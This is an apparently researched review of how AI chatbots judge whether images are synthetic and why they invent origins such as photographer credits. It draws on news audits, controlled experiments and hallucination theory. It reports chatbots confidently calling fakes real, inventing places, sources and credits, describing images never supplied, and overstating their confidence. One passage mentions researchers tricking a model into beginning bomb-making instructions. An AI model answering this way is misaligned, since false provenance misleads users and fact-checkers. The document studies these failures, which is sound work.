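Niko Felix, an OpenAI communications executive, told NewsGuard that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated". If so, the honest answer to both questions about a video without a watermark was that ChatGPT could not tell. It disclosed this limit in only 2.5% of tests, and Felix did not say why it usually doesn't.

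Google's Elijah Lawal replied that the company had so far announced verification only for content made with Google's own AI. NewsGuard had also tested Gemini on five images from Google's Nano Banana Pro, and it recognised all of them as AI-generated after the analysts had removed the watermark. It probably relied on SynthID, which Google designed to survive that kind of removal. Five successes are encouraging but prove little about reliability, because a detector that worked only 55% of the time would still pass five tests in a row about once in twenty tries. xAI, which makes Grok, did not reply to two emails.

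### One synthetic video, 312 answers

Audits that use a fixed set of prompts measure how a chatbot does across many pictures, but they usually test each picture only once or twice. Grok's replies are public, and thousands of people may ask it about the same post, so researchers can study many answers about a single picture.

*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June 2025, during the fighting. The lab used another AI model to pick out nearly 130,000 posts about the conflict. Close to half of those dealt with misinformation and verification, so people were already using Grok as a fact-checker on a large scale.

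The study's counts come from one AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which its uploader presented as Ben Gurion Airport in Tel Aviv. The post drew more than 6.8 million views. The uploader insisted the video was real and dared people to check with Grok. He then tagged Grok himself, and its reply contradicted him. Other users asked anyway, tagging Grok 353 times, and it replied 312 times.

Grok's replies varied widely, sometimes within the same minute. It sometimes denied that anything had happened to the airport and sometimes said that strikes had damaged it. In some replies it attributed the damage to a real Houthi missile attack on Ben Gurion on 4 May. It also identified the airport as one in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. In some of these replies it claimed to have read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, although the only text there was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

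Before X attached a community note (a correction that users write and rate) to the post, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. The figure rises to 34% if it includes replies that confirmed the damage but placed it at another airport.

The three-point difference is the closest any of these audits comes to measuring how often chatbots invent locations for synthetic material. Grok cited the community note 67 times, so at most 245 of its 312 replies can have come before the note, and three percent of 245 is only about seven. Grok accepted the uploader's false story about ten times as often as it confirmed a strike on some other airport. That ratio might be quite different for an image without a caption, since a chatbot would have no story to accept.

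The note helped almost at once. The earliest screenshot of it is from 2:39 pm, and Grok was citing it by 2:40. But some later replies described the video as apparently real footage.

Grok also gave wrong answers about a second AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing after a supposed strike on Tel Aviv, and supported them with live reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Web access made this error more convincing because the reports were accurate accounts of the war, though they contained no evidence that the video was real.

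Grok consistently replied that it could not verify a viral claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli asset and safe in Israel. More than 170 of its replies concerned this claim. Grok could therefore abstain, at least when a claim was made in words.

DFRLab's numbers cover only Grok's replies about one video. Users phrased their questions differently, which may explain some of the variation among the 312 replies. The replies are good evidence that a single answer from Grok was unreliable, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would fail on a different video.

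### False confirmations and new inventions

Full Fact's trial covers many more claims. It doesn't give an error rate, but Full Fact lists every error, and that list is more informative than the headline figure of 39.

Thirty-three of the entries record mistakes the models made before Full Fact published its fact check, and six record mistakes made afterwards. Five of those six repeat an earlier error. Of the 33 earlier entries, 13 concern images or videos that Full Fact calls AI-generated or fake, and 11 concern genuine photographs or footage. The rest concern text, one edited photograph, a video game and a television drama.

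The models made different errors on the two main groups of entries. In all 13 entries about synthetic or fake material, at least one model labelled it real, and only the Wigan rally image was also given a different false identity. In 10 of the 11 entries about genuine material, a model named the wrong event, place or date. Grok described a traffic jam in Armenia as people trying to leave Crimea because of fuel shortages, while Gemini 2.5 Pro described it as the Burning Man festival in Nevada in September 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified a Corpus Christi procession in Poland as a protest in Southampton, and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it as a protest by Polish farmers.

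Part of this pattern comes from the claims being tested. A chatbot can be wrong about a synthetic image circulating as real just by saying "yes". If it says "yes" to a false caption on a genuine video, it repeats the caption's error, which looks like an invented event even if the model added nothing. The list does not always show whether a model repeated a false claim or invented one. But in five entries, different models gave conflicting false identities, so at least one model in each must have given an identity that was not in the claim. Four of those entries are about genuine material, and the fifth is the Wigan entry.

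The list also helps in assessing the companies' objections. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and the newest of the three did make fewer errors.

| Model | First-round entries with an error (of 33) | Of these, synthetic or fake material (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

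If all three Gemini models received every question, this comparison is fairer than the total of 39, because the unknown number of correct answers affects them all in the same way. It partly supports Google's point. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still made seven of these errors, and it repeated two of them after Full Fact had published the correct answer. In one of those two, it claimed that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

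Google and OpenAI both complained about the use of developer access, and that complaint is stronger for synthetic images than for other material. A model Full Fact reached through the API may have lacked the Gemini app's SynthID check, which could have changed the answer for an image made with Google's tools. The check would have made no difference for the procession in Poland. The models had access to the web, since some later cited Full Fact's articles.

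OpenAI's other objection, about using links instead of files, is the most serious for judging how well these models read pictures, and it could affect far more than the Wigan answers. X did not respond to Full Fact.

The second round of questions shows that published corrections help. Of the 33 first-round entries, 28 have no counterpart on the later list, so most of the errors seem to have disappeared once a fact check was online. But corrections could also bring new mistakes. Grok stopped attributing to Zohran Mamdani a remark about Britain that he had not made, but then denied that he was the mayor of New York. Corrections also can't help people who ask before a fact check is published.

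### Chatbots and election fakes

A study by the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, comes closest to the problem of false photographer credits for synthetic images. Between February and August 2026, its researchers used AI tools to make false election material, including scenes of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and an invented raid on a voter registration drive. They then gave the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots got this wrong, even with images they had generated themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

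Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that in their wrong answers, the chatbots made up stories about the images and tied them to events that had or had not happened. He added that they were "crediting images as photos being taken by real people".

Norden, who helped run the tests, said directly that chatbots invented the kind of origin at issue here. His remark about credits is hard to weigh because he did not name a photographer or say how many answers included a credit. He could have been describing a full credit line or only a claim that a person with a camera had taken the picture. The evidence that chatbots name photographers for synthetic images therefore remains thin, though Norden's account makes it more likely that such answers exist.

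The Brennan Center repeated the detection test after California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The law requires companies to put provenance data in the images their tools generate and to offer free detection tools. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots did not check for the new labels. Gemini was the exception. Norden told Hendrix that it now read the metadata, identified AI images better, and gave less confident answers. It reported what the metadata contained and told the user to look for other sources.

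### What can be compared

The Tow Center used only real pictures and NewsGuard used only AI-generated ones. A chatbot that called everything real would have made no mistakes on the Tow Center's real-or-fake question and failed all of NewsGuard's tests, while one that called everything AI-generated would have done the reverse. To measure whether a chatbot can tell the two apart, an audit has to mix them and report both kinds of error for the same model. Comparing the existing results does not do this because the audits tested different versions. The o4-mini-high model rejected six real photographs in 2025, and a different version of ChatGPT accepted Sora videos in January 2026.

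People also struggle to spot AI-generated images. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults spotted images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For generators released since 2025, the rate was 54%, which is close to chance. That figure can't be fairly compared with Gemini's 22% success rate on NewsGuard's unmarked videos, because the material was different and all of NewsGuard's videos were synthetic. But the results do suggest that neither people nor chatbots can rely on looking alone.

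Scoring matters as much as material. Suppose that $n$ answers about synthetic images include $w$ that call the image real and $a$ that abstain. NewsGuard's method gives a failure rate of

$$\frac{w + a}{n},$$

whereas DFRLab's figures for confirmed damage are closer to $w/n$. The same chatbot would look worse in NewsGuard's audit purely because it sometimes admitted that it did not know. The Tow Center's standard has a similar effect. Its 266 unsuccessful answers can include one that gave the right place and date and left the photographer blank, and they also include "John Smith".

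Neither formula contains the number of answers that name a false place, event, source or photographer, and that number can't be calculated from $w$. NewsGuard's "Sora News" answer and a plain "yes, this is real" each count as one failure. To measure invented provenance, an auditor would have to score each claim in the saved answers separately. The Tow Center offers its images, prompts and outputs for download, so somebody could do this for real photographs now.

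The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* presumes that NewsGuard tested Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The Brennan Center's follow-up appears to be the most recent audit, and no published audit seems to cover the models released later in autumn 2026. Full Fact is developing a benchmark for language models. If it includes images and keeps the same questions from one release to the next, it could show whether newer models invent fewer origins.

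## Controlled experiments on attribution and detection

An audit of a deployed chatbot tests the model, its search results, the text around the picture and the wording of the question together, whereas a controlled experiment can vary one of these and hold most of the others fixed. Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which they asked models who took a synthetic photograph, but several experiments have tested parts of that behaviour, and the closest of them used paintings.

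### Crediting imitation paintings to real painters

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, tested whether vision-language models credit AI-generated imitations to the painters they imitate. They started with 39,530 paintings by 128 artists from WikiArt, a public dataset that records who painted each picture. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to caption each painting, then gave the captions to three image generators (Stable Diffusion, Flux and F-Lite) with instructions to closely resemble the painter's work without copying it. This produced nearly 120,000 imitations, each matched to a real painting with similar content.

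GPT-4.1-mini and five open-weight models with 5.6 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral) each answered two yes-or-no questions about every picture. Both questions began "Is this a real painting from" and ended with an artist's name. The first named the true artist, or the imitated artist if the picture was synthetic, and the second named an artist picked at random from the remaining 127. The correct answers were yes and then no for a real painting, and no to both questions for an imitation.

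If $p$ is the percentage of correct answers to one question, the score is

$$C = \frac{p - 50}{50}.$$

A model that guesses gets half the answers right and scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. A model that is right 70% of the time scores (70 − 50)/50 = 0.4. Fu and colleagues also average the scores for the two questions.

A high score on the imitations doesn't show that a model recognised anything, because a model that answers "no" to everything would score a perfect 1 on both questions. On real paintings, the same model would average 0, scoring −1 for the true artist and 1 for the random artist.

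GPT-4.1-mini came close to this case. It rarely attributed a real painting to anyone, even the right painter, and it had the best results on the Stable Diffusion imitations, rejecting the suggested artist for more than 95% of them. Pixtral-12B tended to accept whatever name the question contained. Its score on the imitations was negative, meaning it said "yes" more often than "no". Fu and colleagues consider Pixtral's habit potentially more dangerous for misinformation. That seems right, since wrongly saying "yes" confirms a false credit rather than just withholding a true one.

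Llama 3.2's results are better evidence of real recognition. It scored above 0.4 on both questions about real paintings, which means it accepted the true artist more than 70% of the time, but it rejected almost all of the Flux imitations. A fixed tendency to answer "yes" or "no" would not produce both results.

Accuracy depended heavily on which generator made the image. All six models rejected the suggested artist for most of the Flux and F-Lite imitations, and three were close to 100% correct. They accepted the suggestion more often for Stable Diffusion's imitations, especially when the question named the painter whose style the generator had copied. Stable Diffusion sometimes relied on clichés, adding the swirls of *The Starry Night* to Van Gogh skies that had none in the original, and clocks to imitations of Dalí. A model that identifies painters by such trademarks would also find them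 in these imitations.

The results for individual artists suggest that the name in the question also affected the answer, whatever the picture showed. M.C. Escher ranked last of the 128 artists on real works but first on Stable Diffusion imitations. Salvador Dalí went from 127th to fourth, and Leonardo da Vinci from 104th to third. The much less famous Gustave Loiseau went from 17th to last. Models that tended to say "no" to some names and "yes" to others would produce this pattern. None of the six models accepted the *Mona Lisa* as a real Leonardo. The question's wording may be partly responsible, because "no" is a defensible answer to whether a digital reproduction is a real painting.

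These results apply only partly to photographer credits. Brushwork and subject matter are strong clues to who painted a picture, whereas a news photograph seldom shows who took it. The question also supplied the name, so the experiment measured whether models accept a false credit, not whether they invent one. That is still relevant when a user finds a synthetic picture labelled "Photo: Reuters" and asks a chatbot whether Reuters took it. But the models had to answer yes or no, so they could not abstain, and they were small models from 2025 or earlier. Fu and colleagues avoided open questions because artists' names are hard to extract automatically from free text, and they list the lack of such questions as a gap in their study.

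### Open questions about a picture's source

An older experiment did use open questions. For *Image, Tell me your story!*, Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024) collected 1,676 images from articles by fact-checkers in India, Kenya and South Sudan, and asked models for each image's source (the person who captured or created it), date, location and purpose.

The source was the hardest to get right. From the image alone, GPT-4 scored 2.8 out of 100 for source and 15.7 for location, on a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. Adding text from web pages found by reverse image search raised the scores to 6.5 and 27.6. The measure is somewhat strict. In one case GPT-4 correctly named the photographer but got no credit, because the fact-checkers had named only the website where they found the picture.

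The team also checked GPT-4's answers for 100 images by hand. About 32% were at least partly correct, and another 20% correctly said that there wasn't enough evidence. GPT-4 was wrong more often because it relied on irrelevant web text (about 18% of answers) than because it misread the picture (4%). The images include real photographs with false captions, manipulated pictures and fakes, and the main results don't show how GPT-4 did on synthetic images alone.

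The pixels of a synthetic image can reveal which generator made it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Could AI Trace and Explain the Origins of AI-Generated Images and Text?*, trained three image classifiers to sort pictures into six groups, one for real photographs and one for each of five generators. The classifiers' overall F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false identifications and have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. On photographs with swapped faces, the same kinds of classifier scored only 0.30 to 0.36 at identifying the face-swapping tool.

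These classifiers chose from a short list of generators they were trained on, so they would not recognise a new one. But they show that a synthetic image can contain evidence of the software that made it.

### Telling synthetic photographs from real ones

A model that mistakes a synthetic image for a photograph has no basis for ruling out a photographer. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, measured how often models make this mistake with the kind of picture people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and broken screens. They collected 200 real photographs and had GPT-4o describe each one. Six generators each produced an image from every description, making 1,200 synthetic counterparts.

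Four models judged all 1,400 images, and 136 people without forensic training judged 20 each. The possible answers were "real", "synthetic" and "unsure".

| Generator | Synthetic images that people detected | Average for the four models | Worst and best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% | 1.0%, 14.0% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% | 1.5%, 28.0% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% | 3.5%, 35.0% |
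| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% | 15.5%, 70.0% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% | 71.8%, 99.5% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% | 95.0%, 100% |

The models' only errors were calling synthetic images real. In 800 judgements of real photographs, they never called one synthetic, while people wrongly rejected 35.8% of the real photographs they judged. The chatbots the Tow Center tested had rejected several real news photographs, usually claiming that no news organisation had published them. Tan and colleagues asked their models to judge only what was in the image. Failed searches may therefore lead models to reject real photographs that they would accept from the image alone.

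The models also answered "unsure" only nine times in 5,600 judgements, and all nine answers came from GPT-5.1. Their stated confidence was misleading. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence at 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it chose 7.

The models' explanations were often generic. GPT-5.1 gave a stock reason, such as natural textures or the absence of visible AI artifacts, in 96% of the cases where it called an image real. One synthetic image showed burnt toast on a plate beside freshly diced tomatoes. A participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food that way, but all four models confidently classified it as real.

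There is some evidence that the models could tell real and synthetic images apart better than their verdicts showed. The researchers combined each verdict with its confidence rating to rank images from most real to most synthetic. Gemini 3 Flash ranked a synthetic image as more synthetic than a real one 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people and 50% for guessing. It apparently needed very strong evidence before it would label an image "synthetic".

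The New York Times ran a broader test in February 2026, with more than a dozen detectors and chatbots and over 1,000 scans of images, video and audio. In *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, Stuart Thompson reports that the tools did better on real images than on fakes, which agrees with the legal-evidence study. Many of the detectors quickly flagged a picture of two people laughing that ChatGPT had generated, but ChatGPT itself failed to recognise it moments later. Thompson doesn't say whether ChatGPT was asked about the picture in the same conversation, where the earlier request would have revealed the answer. The article also gives no error rates for individual tools.

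Models are getting better at detecting at least some AI-generated images. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 19 models on 70 real portraits and 140 synthetic ones. In June 2026 the best models were about as accurate as adults in their twenties and thirties. The researchers added five more models in July, and the best models are now more accurate than that age group, though their confidence still matches their accuracy less well. This test was easier in some respects. The models first saw four labelled examples, and the synthetic portraits were made with ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025, so they were older than the images on which Tan and colleagues' models did worst.

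### What image encoders learn from web captions

Newer models might also get better at detecting synthetic images because so many of those on the web now have labels. Zhou, He and colleagues studied this in *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) using visual encoders, the networks that turn pictures into vectors. Some encoders learn from captioned images to place each picture close to the text that describes it. Researchers can give such an encoder a picture and a list of phrases and see which phrase is closest, without training it to detect anything.

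Their list mixed descriptions of content ("portrait", "sunset"), words about authenticity ("real", "AI generated") and names of generators. These were the closest matches for synthetic images from Chameleon, a dataset collected online:

| Encoder | Released | Closest phrase | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | February 2021 | "modern design" | 0.628 |
| SigLIP | March 2023 | "unaltered" | 0.318 |
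| MetaCLIP | September 2023 | "AI generated" | 0.678 |
| SigLIP 2 | February 2025 | "genuine" | 0.385 |
| Perception Encoder | April 2025 | "AI generated" | 0.861 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | July 2025 | "AI generated" | 0.828 |

SigLIP 2 is the exception. The encoder is recent, but Zhou and colleagues say its training data dates from 2022, before synthetic images became common online. This fits their explanation that the other encoders learned the association from captions and other text beside synthetic images.

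They also collected 3,000 images from Reddit's forum for the generator Midjourney. The two newest encoders matched these most closely to "midjourney_images". The researchers call this definitive evidence that the encoders had learned from labels on such platforms. That claim is too strong, because CLIP came out before Midjourney existed and still ranked the same phrase second, though with a much lower score. Something other than Midjourney captions must explain at least CLIP's match.

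A further comparison used DINOv3, an encoder that learns from images without any text. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the output of two versions. The classifier recognised 89.5% of Chameleon's synthetic images using the version that had learned from web images, but only 12.1% using the version that had learned only from satellite images. Exposure to synthetic images on the web could explain the gap, but so could exposure to faces, rooms and streets, which satellite images lack. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved the cause, because retraining such large encoders under controlled conditions would be too expensive.

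If this explanation is right, a model can learn that an image looks AI-generated the same way it might learn a famous photograph's credit, from text that appeared next to similar or identical pictures. But an assistant may not mention what its encoder has detected. The association also concerns a type of image, so it doesn't identify who made a particular one.

### Questions with a false premise

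Asking "Who took this photo?" about an AI-generated image falsely assumes that someone took it. Several experiments have tested how models handle questions with false assumptions, though apparently none has used this one. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with three main types of false premise and thirteen subtypes, classified by the ability a model needs to notice them. The models tested struggled, but training on such questions helped considerably.

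*PVFH-Bench* (2026) tests models with questions about where an object is in a picture that doesn't contain it, and distinguishes two kinds of failure. A model may treat something visible in the picture as evidence of the missing object, or it may cite no visual evidence and assume that the object exists because the question mentions it.

A chatbot could produce a false credit by misreading something visible in the image, or by supplying a photographer's name only because the user asked for one. Grok made the first mistake when it read a Sora watermark as the logo of "Sora News", a source that didn't exist.

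A model can check whether a picture contains a dog by looking for one, but it can't check for a photographer this way, because photographers rarely appear in their own pictures. To reject the premise of "Who took this photo?", the model has to recognise that the image is synthetic, and Tan and colleagues' models usually failed to do that with images from the best generators. A model could therefore do well on questions about missing objects and still invent a photographer.

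### Descriptions of images that were never there

Removing an image shows how much of an answer a model can produce without it. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as X-rays, number plates and paintings, and sent them to models with no image attached. They counted an answer as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty, and used GPT-5 to judge this.

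The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time on average. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

In one answer, Gemini 3 Pro gave a false credit after being asked which art movement a painting belonged to without being shown one. It identified the painting as Giotto's *The Entry into Jerusalem*, from about 1305, and described how the shading on the robes suggested solid bodies underneath. Giotto did paint that scene, just as Rodi Said did photograph Yazidi refugees. Nobody had asked for the artist's name. This is a single published example, so it doesn't show how often models volunteer credits.

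Different models also invented different details. When Asadi and colleagues asked which celestial object a picture showed, without attaching one, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars and its polar ice cap, GPT-4.1 described Saturn and its rings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon.

Mirages were less common in the companies' consumer apps than through developer access, but adding a line that said the message had one attachment raised the rate in the apps to a similar level. Any model in Full Fact's trial that could not open a link was in much the same position as these models, which makes answers like "the back of a bus" less surprising.

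Models also answer questions when the image is wrong or blank. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. It paired questions from ten existing benchmarks with four kinds of image: the correct one, a wrong one of the same type, a wrong one of a different type, and a black rectangle. It reported that the models wrongly answered in 57.3–75.0% of all cases. Since a quarter of the cases had the correct image and could not count as errors, the most cautious model answered 76% (57.3/75) of the questions it should have declined, and the least cautious answered all of them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found a wider range in a similar test of ten models, which gave unsupported answers to 45–88% of questions with a blank or wrong image before any extra training.

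Unlike in these experiments, someone who asks where a synthetic image came from has supplied a picture, but there is no evidence of a photographer. The experiments show that models often answer without the evidence a question calls for, but they don't measure how often models do so when asked about a credit.

### The missing experiment

Suppose that an assistant receives a synthetic image and a question about who took it. Let $R$ mean that it treats the image as a real photograph and $N$ that it names a photographer. Then

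$$P(N) = P(R)\,P(N \mid R) + P(\text{not } R)\,P(N \mid \text{not } R).$$

Detection experiments measure $P(R)$, the probability that an assistant takes a generated image for a photograph. For images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, it averaged about 0.94 across Tan and colleagues' four models. Nobody appears to have measured $P(N \mid R)$, the probability that the assistant then names a photographer, so the detection results don't determine how often assistants invent one. If an assistant never named anyone for an image it recognised as synthetic, about 4.7% of its answers about these images would contain an invented photographer if $P(N \mid R)$ were 5%, and about 47% if it were 50%.

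The other experiments each isolate one influence on that unknown probability. The painting study tests the tendency to accept a name the user suggests, the false-premise benchmarks test the effect of a false assumption in the question, and the missing-image tests measure the tendency to answer without evidence.

To measure the probability directly, researchers would have to ask current assistants open questions about matched real and synthetic photographs. They could make the pairs as Tan and colleagues did, by generating a synthetic image from a description of each real photograph. Some of the real photographs should have a published credit, and others should never have appeared online, so that the right answer about the photographer is "I can't tell" even though there was one. Without the unpublished photographs, researchers could not tell whether assistants invent credits for synthetic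 images in particular or for any picture they can't find.

The researchers should also vary the wording, from the fairly neutral "Where does this picture come from?" to "Who took this photo?", which implies a photographer, and "Did Rodi Said take this?", which names one. They should ask each question with web search on and off, and in some runs they could insert a search result that contains a false credit, which would avoid having to post one online. They should also ask each question without the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes this comparison to identify answers that don't depend on the picture. If an assistant gives the same photographer's name both times, it probably didn't base the name on the picture.

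People would need to check the names, since a photographer and an agency can both be correct answers. The sample would also have to be fairly large. If an assistant names a photographer for one synthetic image in a hundred, researchers would need about 300 synthetic images for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

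## Why a model supplies an origin it does not know

Several causes could lead an assistant to state an origin it has no evidence for, and more than one may contribute to a single answer. Researchers have studied most of these causes in text-only models, so applying their findings to images often depends on analogy.

### The form of a caption

News agency captions follow a pattern. The AP's caption for Alberto Saiz's picture of the Valencia flood, which CJR reproduces, describes people walking through flooded streets, gives the place and date, and ends with "AP Photo/Alberto Saiz" in brackets. A model trained on many such captions can learn the pattern far better than any single credit, because the pattern is in all of them and a given credit may appear with only a few pictures. When a synthetic image looks like a press photograph, the model may write the kind of caption such photographs usually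 have, including a photographer's name.

This is an inference, since no published study seems to have traced a false credit to captions in a model's training data. However, Grok's answer about the girl in Gaza has the form of a photo caption, with an agency, a photographer and an exact date.

Experiments on other subjects show models filling gaps in a similar way. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any images, repeating the request 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered it. This may be because people mostly publish and discuss medical images when something is wrong. Similarly, a model asked who took a news picture could give a press credit because those usually appear beside news pictures.

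A model can also answer from the rest of a scene rather than from the detail it was asked about. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 to replace one object in a picture with an unrelated one, then asked six open-weight models whether the original object was there. The right answer was always no, but the models said yes between 27% and 63% of the time, apparently because the surroundings still suited the missing object. The experiment tested visible objects such as a baseball glove, but a model that reports a glove because the scene looks like baseball might also credit a press photographer because the scene looks like news.

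The need to finish a sentence grammatically may also lead a model to supply an origin it does not know. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which researchers tricked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku into starting to give bomb-making instructions. The model refused only after it had completed a grammatical sentence, and the researchers found that internal signals promoting grammar and consistency had pushed it to continue. An answer that begins "This photo, taken by" also needs a name to be grammatical, though Anthropic did not test photo credits.

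A method from Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, could test the caption explanation directly. It divides a picture into regions, reveals them one after another, starting with those that best support the answer, and records the probability of a chosen word at each step. If $p_r$ is the probability of the word when the first $r$ of $m$ regions are visible, the picture's influence on that word is

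$$I = \sum_{r=1}^{m} \left(p_r - \min_{j} p_j\right).$$

Suppose the probability of "water" rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.8 as three regions of the picture appear. Its influence score is 0 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1. If the probability of a photographer's surname stays at 0.02, its score is 0, and the model must have got the name from language patterns rather than the picture.

Chen and colleagues also caution against simply comparing a word's probability with and without the image, since the probability can rise and then fall as more of the image appears. A high score would not make a credit correct. "Venice" would presumably have scored highly because of the "Venice Beach" shirt that misled Grok. The researchers tested image descriptions and questions about objects, not credits.

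### Rare facts and right-or-wrong grading

Caption habits could explain what an invented answer looks like, but not why later training fails to replace it with "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this in two parts, one for each main stage of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that such a model can also be used to judge statements, by accepting those it gives a high enough probability and rejecting the rest. A model that rarely generated falsehoods would judge well, so where statements are hard to judge, the model must also generate errors, at roughly twice its error rate in judging or more.

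Some facts are hard to judge because they follow no pattern. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model that has never seen the date can't work it out. For facts of this kind, the researchers prove that with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once, $w$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. All three subtracted terms are small when there is plenty of data, each question has many possible wrong answers and the model is well calibrated. In that case, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The formula uses facts seen once because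 their number indicates how many facts the model has not seen at all.

Photo credits are like birthdays in this respect, since nothing in a picture of a flood implies the name Saiz. Apart from famous photographs, many press pictures probably appear with their credits only once or twice, though nobody seems to have counted. Kalai and colleagues define their models broadly enough to include ones that take images, but all their examples are text.

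The proof doesn't quite fit synthetic images. It assumes that every question has one correct answer besides "I don't know", but no name correctly answers "Who took this?" for a synthetic image. The bound therefore applies to credits for real photographs. A model that learned to guess those credits could do the same for synthetic images.

A finished assistant could still say that it doesn't know instead of guessing, and the second stage, post-training, should teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still score an admission of ignorance below a reasonable answer with invented details.

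Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of naming the right photographer. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess scores 0.05 on average and abstaining scores 0, so a developer who selects for high scores will favour the model that guesses. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points and the chance of being right is $p$, the average score for guessing becomes

$$p - (1 - p)k.$$

With a penalty of 3, this is 0.05 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.80, and abstaining is much better. Kalai and colleagues set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the confidence above which the model should answer. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3. (They print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.)

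If a guess has a 5% chance of success, any penalty above 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 points, makes abstaining the better choice. But the penalty works only if the model estimates its chance of success reasonably well. A model that wrongly put its chance at 80% would have an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it would answer despite the penalty of 3. GPT-5.1's overconfidence in the experiment with dented cars and burnt toast suggests that models could well misjudge their chances in this way with images.

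Every photographer's name is wrong for a synthetic image, so a guess scores 0 under right-or-wrong grading, the same as abstaining, and −3 with the penalty. A model that was certain the image was synthetic would gain nothing by guessing under either rule, but models are seldom certain. If a model assigns a probability $r$ to the image being real, a guess scores $0.05r$ on average under right-or-wrong grading. That is more than abstaining would score, even if the model rates the image as probably synthetic.

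The result would change if the test included synthetic images and gave a point for answering "nobody, it's AI-generated". That answer would score $1 - r$ on average, where $r$ is the probability that the picture is real, so naming a photographer would score higher only if the model were more than about 95% sure that the picture was real. The incentive to invent a photographer depends on the questions in the tests as well as on how abstention is scored.

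This argument shows what the grading rewards, but not how much the grading contributes to any assistant's guessing. Common benchmarks rarely include questions about who took a photograph, so the habit of guessing would have to carry over from other questions.

Some evidence from images fits the argument. Lan and colleagues added an "unknown" option to questions about pictures, then removed the pictures. Six of the seven models never chose "unknown", and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. Two of the six could evidently use the option, because they chose it about 80% of the time when given a picture that was mostly noise. The experiment shows that the models were reluctant to choose "unknown", but it can't show the cause because the researchers did not vary how the models had been graded in training.

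### False recognition

A model also needs some way to tell whether it knows an answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in small text models, mainly two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a player or film as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

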